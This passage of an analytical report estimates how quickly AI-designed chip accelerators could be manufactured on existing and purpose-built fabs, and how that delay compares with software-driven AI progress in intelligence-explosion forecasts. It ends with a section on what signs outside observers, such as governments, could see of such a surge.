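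Qualification can also stop mattering. The 60-day wafer time is realistic for a few sample lots, but less so for 90 wafers a day. The engineer in the jms_embedded thread says each production line has very few top-priority slots a month. Price is a smaller obstacle. Fudzilla cites a JPMorgan report that some TSMC customers pay premiums of up to twice the normal price for "hot runs". Assuming $20,000 per wafer and 30 good dies per wafer, the maximum premium would add $40,000 per wafer, or about $1,300 per accelerator.

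If the samples get top priority but the volume wafers take the usual 120 days, the first volume chips would be ready on 27 June with priority packaging. The samples would still arrive on 28 April, leaving 60 days for testing, which is enough for the conventional two-month programme. Cutting the tests to three weeks would put the first thousand chips into service sooner, but steady volume would not start any earlier.

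The same thing could happen in a purpose-built fab. If volume wafers took the 50 days that Rapidus promises for ordinary lots, the total with production at risk would be 84 days, and engineers would have 30 days for testing instead of 14. If the chip had a new contact layout, the probe card would take six weeks to arrive, 17 days after the first wafers were finished. Processing those wafers in ten days instead of 20 would only make them wait longer for the card.

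The most important case for AI design is a company that has not reserved capacity. *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* (Culpium) reports that customers must pay for capacity about six months before manufacturing starts. To start wafers on 23 January 2027, the company in the example would have had to commit in July 2026, before it had finished the specification. If it committed on 1 January instead, its wafers would start around 1 July. The design could then take more than five months without delaying the chip, so finishing it in two weeks would save no time.

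Large customers can avoid this by booking wafers first and deciding later which chip to make. A newcomer can do the same if it is willing to pay for capacity before it has a design. But if it also has to order new packaging machines, which take seven to nine months to arrive, faster wafer processing will not help much either.

### Why Jalapeño and Rubin took longer

In an existing plant, the first packaged samples take at least 102 days from tapeout. Volume production comes 123 days after tapeout if the manufacturer commits to it before validating the samples, or 218 days if it validates them first. The two 2026 programmes were much slower.

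Jalapeño's samples took about six months. The normal pace for masks, wafers and packaging is nearly seven, so OpenAI was slightly faster than normal but much slower than the 3.4-month minimum. First deployment was due about 13 months after tapeout, more than three times the minimum for at-risk production. Most of the output is due about two years after tapeout, compared with seven months in the cautious order.

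Rubin's timeline is better measured from August 2025 than from the package tapeout that October. On a trip to Taiwan that August, Huang said that six Rubin chips had taped out, according to Notebookcheck, and later that month he told investors that they were in the fab (TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms next-gen Rubin AI GPUs with HBM4 are in the fab*). Rubin therefore took at least 12 months, rather than ten, to reach first shipments in late August 2026.

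Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026) reported that all six chips were back from Nvidia's manufacturing partners by 5 January 2026. That is consistent with the 102-day minimum for making and packaging the dies. TSMC had at least 131 days if it started them in August or earlier, though an October start would have left at most 96, slightly less than the minimum.

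Most of the difference between these programmes and the minimum comes after the samples. Rubin took more than seven and a half months from the chips' return to first shipments, and Jalapeño's plan has about seven months between samples and deployment, compared with three weeks in the minimum with production at risk. Three weeks of testing and then a second pass at the normal pace would take 211 days, or about seven months, so both programmes had roughly enough time to test the first chips before making their volume chips. The dates don't show whether they did, because other work could have filled those months.

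For Jalapeño, some of that work was bring-up, which had taken three months by late August, compared with the one week counted in the minimum. OpenAI also made an improved version, B0, while a company aiming only for the minimum time would have shipped the first version.

The Rubin GPU also had to work with five other new chips on the same platform, including a processor and several networking chips, so a delay to any one of them could hold up complete systems. Nvidia sent customers the first samples in late February, and they had to qualify the platform themselves before preparing to deploy it (3DTested's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*). Suppliers also have to increase output together, and Nvidia counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries involved in that effort. A company that put a new chip into its own existing servers could avoid much of this work,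 but it would have to keep the same connections, power and cooling.

Nvidia also had less reason to hurry than a company with nothing else to sell. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* forecast that Blackwell would outship Rubin in 2026 because Blackwell's platform and supply chain were more mature. It also described TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity, which Rubin needs, as very tight. Nvidia planned to ramp up Rubin volume in the fourth quarter of 2026 and expand shipments in the first half of 2027, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA confirms Vera Rubin launch for Q3 as Blackwell demand keeps climbing*.

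The minimum excludes ordinary delays. Wang cites a 2024 survey in which 75% of custom chip projects ran behind schedule. Some of those delays came from design, which AI could shorten, but a late substrate or a broken machine would still hold up production.

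## How do published estimates compare with this total?

Most published estimates imply that a new accelerator takes seven months to a year to get from tapeout to the start of volume production. The minimum for existing plants is four months if the company starts volume wafers before testing the first chips (production at risk), or about seven if it tests them first. Much of the gap arises because the published figures describe the industry's ordinary pace, whereas the minimum assumes that one chip gets priority. Some of the estimates also measure a different interval.

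### Counting weeks in the factory

The most explicit public model comes from Princeton. Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, in *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture* (2023), wanted designers to be able to predict how long a chip would take to reach the market, after the shortages of the early 2020s had caught many of them out. Their model adds up four phases:

$$T = T_{\text{design}} + T_{\text{layout}} + T_{\text{fab}} + T_{\text{pack}}$$

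The paper calls the second phase "tapeout", but it means the work that leads up to tapeout in the usual sense, such as placing the gates, wiring them together and checking the layout. Instant design would remove the first two phases. The time in the fab is

$$T_{\text{fab}} = \frac{W_{\text{ahead}} + W}{\mu} + L$$

where $W_{\text{ahead}}$ is the number of other customers' wafers in the queue, $W$ is the number the new chip needs, $\mu$ is the foundry's output per month, and $L$ is the time one lot takes to go through the fab. If a package contains several kinds of die, the slowest kind sets $T_{\text{fab}}$, because packaging can't start until they have all arrived.

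Ning and colleagues set $L$ to 20 weeks at 5 nanometres, the most advanced process in the model, and 12 weeks on old processes. Packaging takes at least six more weeks, so the first packaged 5-nanometre chips arrive about 26 weeks after the wafers start if there is no queue. This is close to the 27 weeks that wafers and CoWoS packaging take at today's normal pace, though the model has slower wafer production and faster packaging. Its six weeks is probably too short for CoWoS, since it applies to every kind of chip.

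The model's estimate ends when the chip is packaged. Adding about three weeks beforehand to make the masks and three weeks to two months afterward for testing gives seven to nine months from tapeout to an approved chip.

For a large order, the formula gives the time until the last chip is finished. A million accelerators need about 33,000 wafers. The model assumes 5-nanometre capacity of 97,000 wafers a month, so a foundry could start all the wafers within ten days if it made nothing else. At a more realistic 2,750 wafers a month, starting them all would take a year. The model would then give about 18 months for the million chips, even though the first ones would be finished after six.

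Ning and colleagues set the queue time to zero because public lead times rarely distinguish one process from another. That is reasonable for a customer with reserved capacity, but a new TSMC customer has to commit about six months ahead, which has the same effect as a six-month queue.

These figures only weakly support the seven-to-nine-month estimate. Ning and colleagues warn that company secrecy makes the model's absolute values impossible to verify, and they use the model mainly to compare designs. In one comparison, they ask how quickly a company could remake 10 million of Apple's old A11 phone processors, and find that the 28-nanometre process would be faster than any newer one, partly because layout effort in the model grows exponentially on newer processes. If AI did the layout in days, the remaining difference between 28 and 5 nanometres would be eight weeks of fab latency, and a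 company in a hurry would have less reason to settle for an old process.

Negele studied the interval from tapeout to mass production because it limits how quickly better chips can help AI design even better ones. The paper's abstract mentions estimates of how long each step takes and possible ways to speed the steps up, but gives no figures.

Negele concludes that going faster would cost more than is currently profitable, yet production at risk is usually profitable. Both can be true if companies already take the profitable measures and stop where saving another week would cost more than it earns.

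### Shares of a whole project

Wang starts from the length of a complete project and asks how much of it would remain if AI sped up each stage by a different amount:

$$R = h + \sum_i \frac{w_i}{s_i}$$

$R$ is the new project time as a fraction of the old one, $w_i$ is the share of the old time that stage $i$ took, and $s_i$ is how many times faster the stage becomes. The extra term $h$ is the time the team spends managing evidence that the design is correct. The table adds this overhead to the shares Wang gives for a custom chip:

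| Stage | Share of original time | Share left with instant design |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and coding | 0.15 | 0 |
| Verification | 0.35 | 0 |
| Integration and physical checks | 0.20 | 0 |
| Fabrication, assembly and production test | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Later testing and qualification | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Added overhead ($h$) | – | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Instant design therefore leaves 33% of the original time, a speed-up of about three times, but this is only an illustration because the shares are made up. Wang's own scenarios for 2027 to 2031 are much less extreme. The central one makes coding four times faster and verification twice as fast, which saves 32% of the project time, and the most optimistic one saves 50%.

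Converting 33% into months requires a project length, and the end point is again inconsistent. Krishna and colleagues write that bringing a leading-edge design to market takes 18 to 36 months. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), which describes an improved version of their AI design agent, gave the same range for reaching tapeout.

If the range of 18 to 36 months covers the whole project, 33% of it is 6 to 12 months. If the range stops at tapeout, it covers only the first 70% of Wang's project, so the whole project takes 26 to 51 months and 33% of that is 8.5 to 17 months.

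Wang's shares best match factory times if a project lasts about three years. Fabrication, assembly and production test, at 20% of a three-year project, would take 7.2 months, almost exactly as long as masks, wafers and packaging take at the normal pace. In an 18-month project they would take 3.6 months, which an existing plant could manage only for a top-priority lot. If design were instant, a three-year project would shrink to about a year.

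### The delay in models of AI progress

People who forecast AI progress usually need only one number for the chip delay, and they spend much less effort on it than on software. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, built at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, simulates AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating some work to automating nearly all of it. The model includes software research, hardware research, rising spending on training runs, and a "hardware adoption delay" between a chip's design and its commercial release. The default delay is one year, with a conservative value of 2.5 years and an aggressive value of zero.

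The conservative value is the time to build a new fab. It roughly matches Wei's two to three years for construction but excludes the one to two years he allows for ramping up production. Ning and colleagues estimate that a new fab takes three to four years to begin production.

The aggressive value is for new designs that existing production lines can make immediately. It is too low for any accelerator made with today's process, because the physical steps and a week of testing would take 23 days from tapeout even with no waiting.

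The one-year default is an average over improvements that need a new fab and improvements that don't. If a new fab takes 2.5 years and a new design on an existing process takes the four-month minimum, the average is one year when about 30% of improvements need a new fab. If a new design instead takes a year, as Rubin did from die tapeout to first shipments, the average is one year only when no improvements need a new fab. So one year is a fair estimate for a new chip at Rubin's pace, but it's probably too short for hardware progress as a whole.

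The model has no separate delay for producing the new chips in quantity. After their commercial release, the chips would still take months or years to make up a significant share of the world's computing power.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research nonprofit Forethought, gives a vaguer estimate for chips. It compares the delays in three ways AI could speed up its own improvement. Better software takes about three months to have an effect, roughly the time needed to train a leading model, while new chip factories take years. Better chip technology falls in between at "many months", because factories must adopt the technology and make a stock of new chips.

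"Many months" is a judgement, and the main text doesn't break it down into masks, wafers, packaging and testing. A companion piece, Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), carries a warning that it is a rough research note. It repeats the same three delays, so the agreement between the two isn't independent evidence.

"Chip technology" is also a broad category that includes chip design at Nvidia, process development at TSMC and research at ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV machines. An early objection to the paper, which Forethought accepted, was that ASML's improvements must take longer than months because they often require new fabs. According to the paper's appendix, fabs can often start making a new Nvidia design without delay, but ASML has to build any improved machine before a fab can install it.

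Being able to start without delay means only that the first wafer can start right away. At the existing-plant minimum, the first approved chips still come four months after tapeout. "Many months" fits both four months and Rubin's year, so we can't tell from the phrase which is closer to the truth.

Other models have no single delay to compare with this total. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, slows the growth of computing power through adjustment costs, which make each addition more expensive the faster companies expand. Users can make these costs severe, or flatten them to represent a breakthrough in fabrication. Adjustment costs capture shortages of machines and factories better than a fixed delay does, but they don't represent the weeks a wafer spends in the fab.

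AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25 times a year through 2027, with a factor of 1.35 from more efficient chips and 1.65 from higher production. At that rate, chips made in the previous 12 months would supply about 56% of the total, ignoring retirements. Even after a year of full production, a new design could therefore account for only about half of the computing power in use. A forecast of the whole stock can differ by a year from an estimate of the time from tapeout without contradicting it.

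Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* measures the lead time from when a company plans a new AI model to when it deploys the model. This lead time grows with the size of the project, because a company can rent chips for a small model but needs new data centres and more chip production for a very large one. Designing chips faster would shorten the lead time only if the company was waiting for the design.

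### Six to nine months, and a saving of 18

In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, Shibo Chen gives one of the shortest estimates, predicting that many advanced chip projects will take six to nine months and simpler ones less. Chen argues that faster validation on real hardware will make chip development resemble software engineering.

The prediction is plausible for a new accelerator on an existing process. Two weeks of AI design, seven months of manufacturing at the normal pace and three weeks of testing add up to about eight months, if the company starts volume wafers at risk, before testing the first chips. If its wafers got top priority, a company could test first and still finish within eight months. Chen's supporting claim that test-chip turnaround is moving from months towards days is harder to accept for this kind of chip, because an 80-layer wafer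 needs about a week of processing even with no waiting. The claim could well be true of FPGAs.

*ZettaLith* estimates that its proposed accelerator would save 12 to 18 months over conventional designs, which is more than the whole existing-plant minimum. The saving comes mostly from using a new process earlier. The design needs only about 40% of a wafer's area to yield working dies, so production could begin while the process was still too immature for other large chips. An accelerator on a process that TSMC already runs in volume would save little time this way.

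### The estimates on one clock

The last column of the table converts each estimate to the time from tapeout to the start of volume production, which is when the company has both an approved design and chips from volume wafers.

| Estimate | What it measures | Published figure | Tapeout to start of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing-plant minimum | Specification to volume production | – | 4–7 months |
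| Ning and colleagues | Wafer start to packaged chip, 5 nm | 26 weeks | 7–9 months, with masks and testing added |
| Chen | Whole project | 6–9 months | Less than 9 months |
| Liberty Times on TSMC | Around tapeout to mass production | 3 quarters | 9 months |
| Wang, 18- to 36-month project | Start of project to qualified die | 33% of the original time | 5–11 months |
| Davidson | Finished design to commercial release | 1 year (0–2.5) | 12 months (0–30) |
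| Ishimaru, less 18–24 months of design | Concept to shipment | 3 years | 12–18 months |
| Forethought | New chip technology to a stock of chips | "Many months" | No figure |
| Negele | Tapeout to mass production | None in the abstract | No figure |

The row for Wang leaves out the 3% overhead, most of which would come before tapeout. It also assumes that the 18 to 36 months cover the whole project. If that period ends at tapeout, the result is 8 to 15 months.

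The published figures run from six months to three years, but much of that spread disappears in the last column. Ishimaru described three-year projects in which people spend a year or two on design, while Chen predicted that projects without that work would take six to nine months. The agreement around nine months is somewhat better evidence than any single row, because Ning and colleagues built their estimate up from factory latencies, while the TSMC figure is what the company says it achieves. But both probably draw on the same industry conventions, and the TSMC figure comes from a newspaper's paraphrase.

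### Where the disagreements are real

With three weeks of testing in both cases, the normal pace takes about eight months (232 days) from tapeout, and the existing-plant minimum is about four months (123 days). All of the 109 days saved come from masks, wafers and packaging no longer waiting behind other customers' orders. No source in the table claims that this is impossible. It is unclear whether a foundry would give this priority to volume wafers as well as to a few sample lots, and that depends more on the customer's bargaining power than on engineering.

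The estimates also differ on testing. Ning and colleagues leave out everything after production test. Wang's 10% for testing would be 3.6 months of a three-year project, close to the three months that OpenAI had spent on Jalapeño's bring-up by August. The existing-plant minimum includes three weeks for testing, which is a better fit for a cloud provider using its own chips than for a company that sells them.

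A larger disagreement could arise over whether the chip needs a respin. Both Ning and colleagues' formula and Wang's stage formula describe a project whose first version works. A full respin at the normal pace would add about seven months, turning seven to nine months into 14 to 16. Wang covers respins in a separate formula and thinks avoiding them could matter more than speeding up any stage. Two forecasters who agree on every factory time could therefore still differ by half a year if only one expects AI to get the design right.

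The deepest disagreement is about whether the physical delays will stay as they are. Forethought argues that a large, rapid improvement in AI software could shorten the other delays too, including the time to make chips. It considers making chips in a day as a theoretical limit, by analogy with fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, but doesn't predict that anyone will reach it.

IBM's SWIFT line made chips in about a day, but those chips had four layers, and a modern accelerator has about 80. Making an accelerator in a day would require a different manufacturing process, with far fewer or far quicker steps. Developing that process would also take time, and designers would then have to wait for a new design kit.

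How much AI could shorten that development depends on how many experiments engineers would still have to run on real wafers. If better simulation replaced most of them, a new process might arrive much sooner than past ones did. If engineers still had to run wafers to learn how each new step behaved, every round of experiments would take days or weeks in the fab, however quickly the AI analysed the results. None of these estimates includes the number of rounds, so they don't show how long a much faster process would take to develop.

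## How soon could AI-designed accelerators follow a software-driven jump in capability?

Accelerators designed by a newly capable AI could enter service about four and a half months after the specification was finished, if today's plants gave them top priority. If the AI's software doubled in efficiency every three months, its efficiency on the chips already installed would nearly triple in that time. The new chips would then need several more months of production before they supplied much of the world's computing power.

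### Software moves first

An AI that improves its own software can run the improved version on the chips it already has. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that companies can use an improved AI for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually depends on years of manufacturing and construction. New factories do take years, but a new chip made on an existing process takes less time.

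Suppose better software doubles the useful work that a fixed set of chips can do every $D$ months. If new chips take $L$ months to arrive, software improves in the meantime by a factor of

$$G = 2^{L/D}$$

If capability doubles every three months, it grows by a factor of 4 during a 6-month delay and by a factor of 32 during a 15-month delay. An existing plant needs about 6 months if it starts production at risk and the first wafers need one round of yield corrections. At the normal pace, with one full respin, it needs about 15 months.

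| Delay | Doubling every month | Every 3 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-time minimum (26 days) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| Purpose-built minimum (68 days) | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Existing-plant minimum (138 days) | 23 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 64 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Existing plant, cautious order (233 days) | 200 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| 15 months | 33,000 | 32 | 2.4 |

A three-month doubling would be much faster than recent software progress. Forethought cites an estimate that effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) has grown about tenfold a year. That is a doubling every 3.6 months, but much of that growth came from buying more and better chips.

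The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. According to Chan and colleagues, once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if the returns to research effort, $r$, are above 1 and fades if they are below 1. The estimates they cite for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months if $r$ stayed at those levels and there were no other obstacles.

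With a constant $r$, the pace follows a curve that would become infinite at some time $T$, which is 20 months if the pace is tenfold at 18. The progress made during a delay $L$, measured in months of progress at the starting pace, is then

$$P = T \ln\frac{T}{T-L}$$

If software progress accelerated, a 6-month delay would cover about 7 months' worth of progress at the initial pace, but a 15-month delay would cover 28. Software that initially doubled every three months would improve about 5-fold during the shorter delay and 600-fold during the longer one, compared with 4-fold and 32-fold at a constant pace. If each doubling instead took 25% longer than the one before, software would improve only 12-fold in 15 months. Forecasts for longer delays therefore depend much more on whether software progress speeds up or slows down than on saving a few weeks in the fab.

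A shortage of computing power is one reason progress might slow. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that thought 30 times faster, a 900-fold increase in mental work. The researchers expected that the computing power needed for experiments would still hold progress back. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not sustain an explosion in capability if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it might if small experiments predict large ones well enough.

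### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It concluded that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

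Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively guesses AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

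This measures how fast benchmark scores rise, so it does not give a value for $D$. The scores reflect everything that goes into a model, including growing training compute, although METR is confident that faster growth in that compute does not explain the acceleration. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace would halve the doubling time. A software doubling time of 12 months would fall to 6, and the gain during the existing-plant minimum would rise from a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

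In September, Naam (2026) wrote in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, and he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published six weeks later, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

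Part of the disagreement may come from differences in access to models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that interpretation. Even so, a doubling of pace is far from proof that AI could sustain the three-month doublings in the table.

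### From the first chip to a changed fleet

The first thousand new accelerators would hardly change the world's computing power. What matters more is how quickly they add to or replace the installed chips (the fleet). If factories switch all their output to the new design at once, the fleet's computing power grows by a factor of

$$F = 1 + a\,g\,t$$

where $a$ is the computing power that a year's output of the old designs would add, as a share of what is installed, $g$ is the gain per chip, and $t$ is the time in years.

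Suppose a year's output of the old designs would add as much computing power as is now installed ($a = 1$). Three months of output would then add a quarter of the installed total. If the new chips are four times better, three months of output would double the total.

| Gain per chip | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (old design) | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 times | 1.4 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
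| 4 times | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 6 | 11 |

Forethought makes the same assumption about annual output, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months. Newer data from Epoch AI support it. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If growth is steady at a factor of $k$ a year, current sales add $\ln k$ times the installed total per year. That is 1.2 times the installed total at Emberson's growth rate, and 0.9 times if the total grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, so a year's sales roughly equal the installed total.

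It is too optimistic to assume that all production would switch at once. If the new design's share of output rose steadily over three months, the fleet would be 1.6 times its original size at the end of that period, rather than twice. If the rise took nine months, the fleet would be only 1.4 times its original size after the first three, barely larger than with the old design alone.

The mix of chips can change quickly once several designs are in production, as it did with Google's TPUs (its own AI chips). The total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Most of the increase came from a rise of about 65% in the number of chips, and the average chip was only about 21% more powerful.

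A single company could upgrade its own chips faster than the industry could upgrade the world's. Suppose a company owns a tenth of the world's computing power and buys a fifth of the new chips. If those chips were four times better, three months of purchases would triple its computing power. It could also use the new chips first where they help most, such as in training its next model or running AI researchers.

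### Power, buildings and software

A finished accelerator still needs a server, a network, cooling and electricity. At the power draw planned for Jalapeño's racks, a million accelerators and their host computers would use about 1.25 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor. A company that already had buildings and power ready for older chips could install the new ones instead, if they fitted the same servers. A company that needed new buildings might wait longer for them than for the chips.

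If there were no spare power, each new chip would have to replace an old one. Suppose new and old chips draw the same power, and three months of output is enough to replace a quarter of the fleet. If each new chip did four times the work of an old one, total computing power would rise to 1.75 times the original, instead of the 2 times possible if the old chips could keep running. If the new chips were cheaper but did no more work per watt, replacing old ones would add no computing power. Energy efficiency is therefore worth more than a lower chip price when power is short.

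Software is probably the easiest of these obstacles for a highly capable AI, which could write most of it while the fab processed the wafers. But a chip that was four times better on paper would be only twice as good at first if its software used it half as efficiently as existing software used the old chips.

Raw computing speed can also understate what new chips add. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A chip designed to run AI agents could therefore be more useful than its computing speed suggests.

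### How much better could the chips be?

People Forethought interviewed about chip design thought that a narrow AI designer working 100 times as fast as humans might increase computation per dollar by 1.5 to 4 times over the following year. They thought a "perfect" GPU design might increase it by 10 to 100 times or more.

Both estimates are very speculative. They appear in a rough research note by Forethought, which gives the interviewees' ranges but not their reasoning. From these ranges, the note calculates that the pace of hardware progress would increase 2 to 4 times with the fast designer and 4 to 14 times with a perfect design reached within two years. These figures imply an ordinary pace of 18% to 41% a year, depending on which pair of numbers one uses, so the two estimates are only loosely consistent with each other.

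Measured gains so far are much smaller. OpenAI's models made some of Jalapeño's main circuits 8% to 10% smaller. Tom's Hardware reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaChip has produced layouts for three generations of TPUs and that Synopsys' design-optimisation software has contributed to more than 100 production tapeouts. It also reports that AI does best on narrow, well-defined tasks and still needs a lot of human guidance. Redwood's projections imply about 3.3 times the throughput per watt of Nvidia's Jetson. That is within the range for a fast designer, but nobody has manufactured Redwood, and its advantage comes partly from being more specialised.

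A design that stays on an existing process also has to use existing memory. If a chip spends half its time waiting for data from its memory stacks, even an infinitely fast processor would only double the chip's speed. A better architecture could reduce the waiting by moving less data, but the memory limit still makes gains of 10 to 100 times much less plausible than gains of 1.5 to 4 times. Forethought estimates that chip technology as a whole could improve by about a millionfold before reaching physical limits, but most of that would presumably take new processes as well as new designs.

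An AI could produce larger gains by specialising a chip for one type of model and removing everything that model does not need. But if the software kept changing while the fab processed the wafers, the company might have stopped using that type of model by the time the chip arrived. The faster software improves, the more a company would prefer a flexible chip to one designed perfectly for today's software.

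A gain from chips can be expressed as the time software would need to achieve the same improvement:

$$t_{\text{equivalent}} = D \log_2 g$$

Replacing the whole fleet with chips four times better would be worth six months of software progress at a three-month doubling time, or two years at a 12-month doubling time. New chips therefore matter most if software progress is slow, or if it stalls for lack of computing power.

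### Does the delay keep an early surge dependent on software?

Many people who study this scenario expect software to drive the first part of a surge and better chips to contribute later. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that a software surge could be especially fast because physical manufacturing does not limit it. Training new models also takes time, but companies can improve an existing model between training runs.

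This view fits existing plants well. With a three-month doubling time, software would improve by 2.9 times before the first chips were approved, or 5.9 times if the company tested samples before starting volume wafers. The new chips could not contribute much until later, because factories would still have to make enough of them to replace the existing fleet.

Factories built for speed would weaken the argument. Software would improve by a factor of only 1.7 in the 68 days of the purpose-built minimum. At the process-time minimum the factor would be 1.2, so the first chips would arrive before software had changed much. The main delay would then be producing enough chips.

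Existing plants would keep making old designs while the new one was in the fab, so the surge would not depend entirely on software. At the current rate of sales, they would add about 38% to the world's computing power in 138 days, which could help if the software researchers were short of computing power for experiments. A surge might also stall for lack of computing power before any AI-designed chips arrived, and resume when they did.

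### Could AI shorten the delay?

A sufficiently capable AI might reorganise the factories and shorten the wait for new chips. In Forethought's rapid scenario, this happens after software improves at least a millionfold within months. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, noting that experiments, specialised supply chains and regulation could hold back even an AI that was superhuman at most things.

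AI could achieve some of this without new machines. Getting top priority depends mostly on bargaining with the foundry, but better scheduling could shorten the remaining queues. If AI cut wafer processing to the 37 days of raw process time in the earlier queueing example, the minimum for an existing plant would fall from 138 days to 115.

Shortening this time much further would require different equipment. Suppose AI and robots could build a fast new factory and bring it to full output in one year, instead of three or more. The factory could save 70 days on each later chip, but software that doubled every three months would improve 16-fold during that year, and it would still have to run on chips from existing plants.

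In the rapid scenario, a millionfold software improvement within a year would require about 20 doublings, or one every 18 days. At that pace, software would improve nearly 200-fold during the existing-plant minimum. Even if AI somehow reached the process-time minimum of 26 days, software would improve 2.7-fold before the chips were ready. Shortening the delay could bring the chips forward by months, but they would still arrive well after the software improvements.

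AI could most plausibly shorten the delay greatly by inventing a different manufacturing process, but developing one would probably take too long to help the first generation of chips.

### Is the delay felt only once?

A company can start one chip before the previous one is finished. If it taped out a new design every month and used existing plants, the first chip would enter service after 138 days and another would follow each month. The delay would postpone the start of hardware progress but not limit how often better chips arrived. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* describes a chip-design startup's related vision, in which AI designs better chips faster and models and hardware improve together. Sequoia is an investor in the startup, so its account is likely to be favourable.

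A new chip design every month looks affordable. At a million accelerators a year, each design would sell about 83,000 units. If a mask set cost $30 million, masks would add about $360 to each chip. The mask shop would have to make 80 masks a month, which would keep at least two writing machines busy. All the designs would need to use the same package and servers, because production would never reach full output if those changed every month.

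The delay would still affect what the company could learn from earlier chips before designing the next one. By the time an existing plant delivered the first packaged samples, the company would have taped out three more designs. If the foundry's models the AI relied on were wrong about some circuit, all four chips could have the same fault.

Better software could improve every monthly design immediately, so the delay would affect software-driven progress mainly once. But if new chips run a better AI, which then designs still better chips, each round has to wait for the new chips. Ignoring the time needed to build up a useful number of them, this loop could repeat at most 2.6 times a year in existing plants, 5.4 times in purpose-built ones and 14 times at the process-time minimum.

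Forethought estimates about a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself. Its evidence is that each doubling of hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. But those gains came from better manufacturing processes as well as better designs, so monthly redesigns on one process may achieve less.

### What observers could see coming

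The delay gives governments, and others watching for a software surge, some time to respond to the extra computing power. But the surge could be hard to notice from outside, because AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues warn that existing reporting rules do not adequately cover this internal use. METR learned about Anthropic's unreleased models only because the company gave it access.

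A new chip produces more observable signs, starting with the tapeout. The table lists the days between each event and the first approved chips if production starts at risk.

| Event | Existing-plant minimum | Purpose-built minimum | Process-time minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapeout and mask orders | 123 | 53 | 23 |
| First wafers start | 116 | 48 | 20 |
| First wafers finished | 56 | 28 | 13 |
| First packaged samples | 21 | 14 | 7 |

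At today's pace the warning can be much longer. About a year before the first complete systems shipped, Huang announced that Nvidia's six Rubin chips had taped out. But Nvidia chose to make that public. The customer, the foundry and their suppliers are the most likely to know about a tapeout, and they usually keep it confidential.

Public data mostly come too late to give early warning. Epoch AI tracks quarterly chip sales and where the chips end up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These figures can show changes in a fleet only after the chips have shipped. A government that wanted earlier warning could require the few foundries able to make advanced accelerators to report tapeouts and large wafer orders.

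One new accelerator would be weak evidence of a software surge, since companies tape them out all the time. It would be more unusual for a company to tape out several within a few weeks, pay for top priority and start thousands of wafers before testing any samples. By the time a foundry noticed this pattern, the surge could already be well under way. A company that relied on better software and more chips of existing designs would not need a new tapeout.
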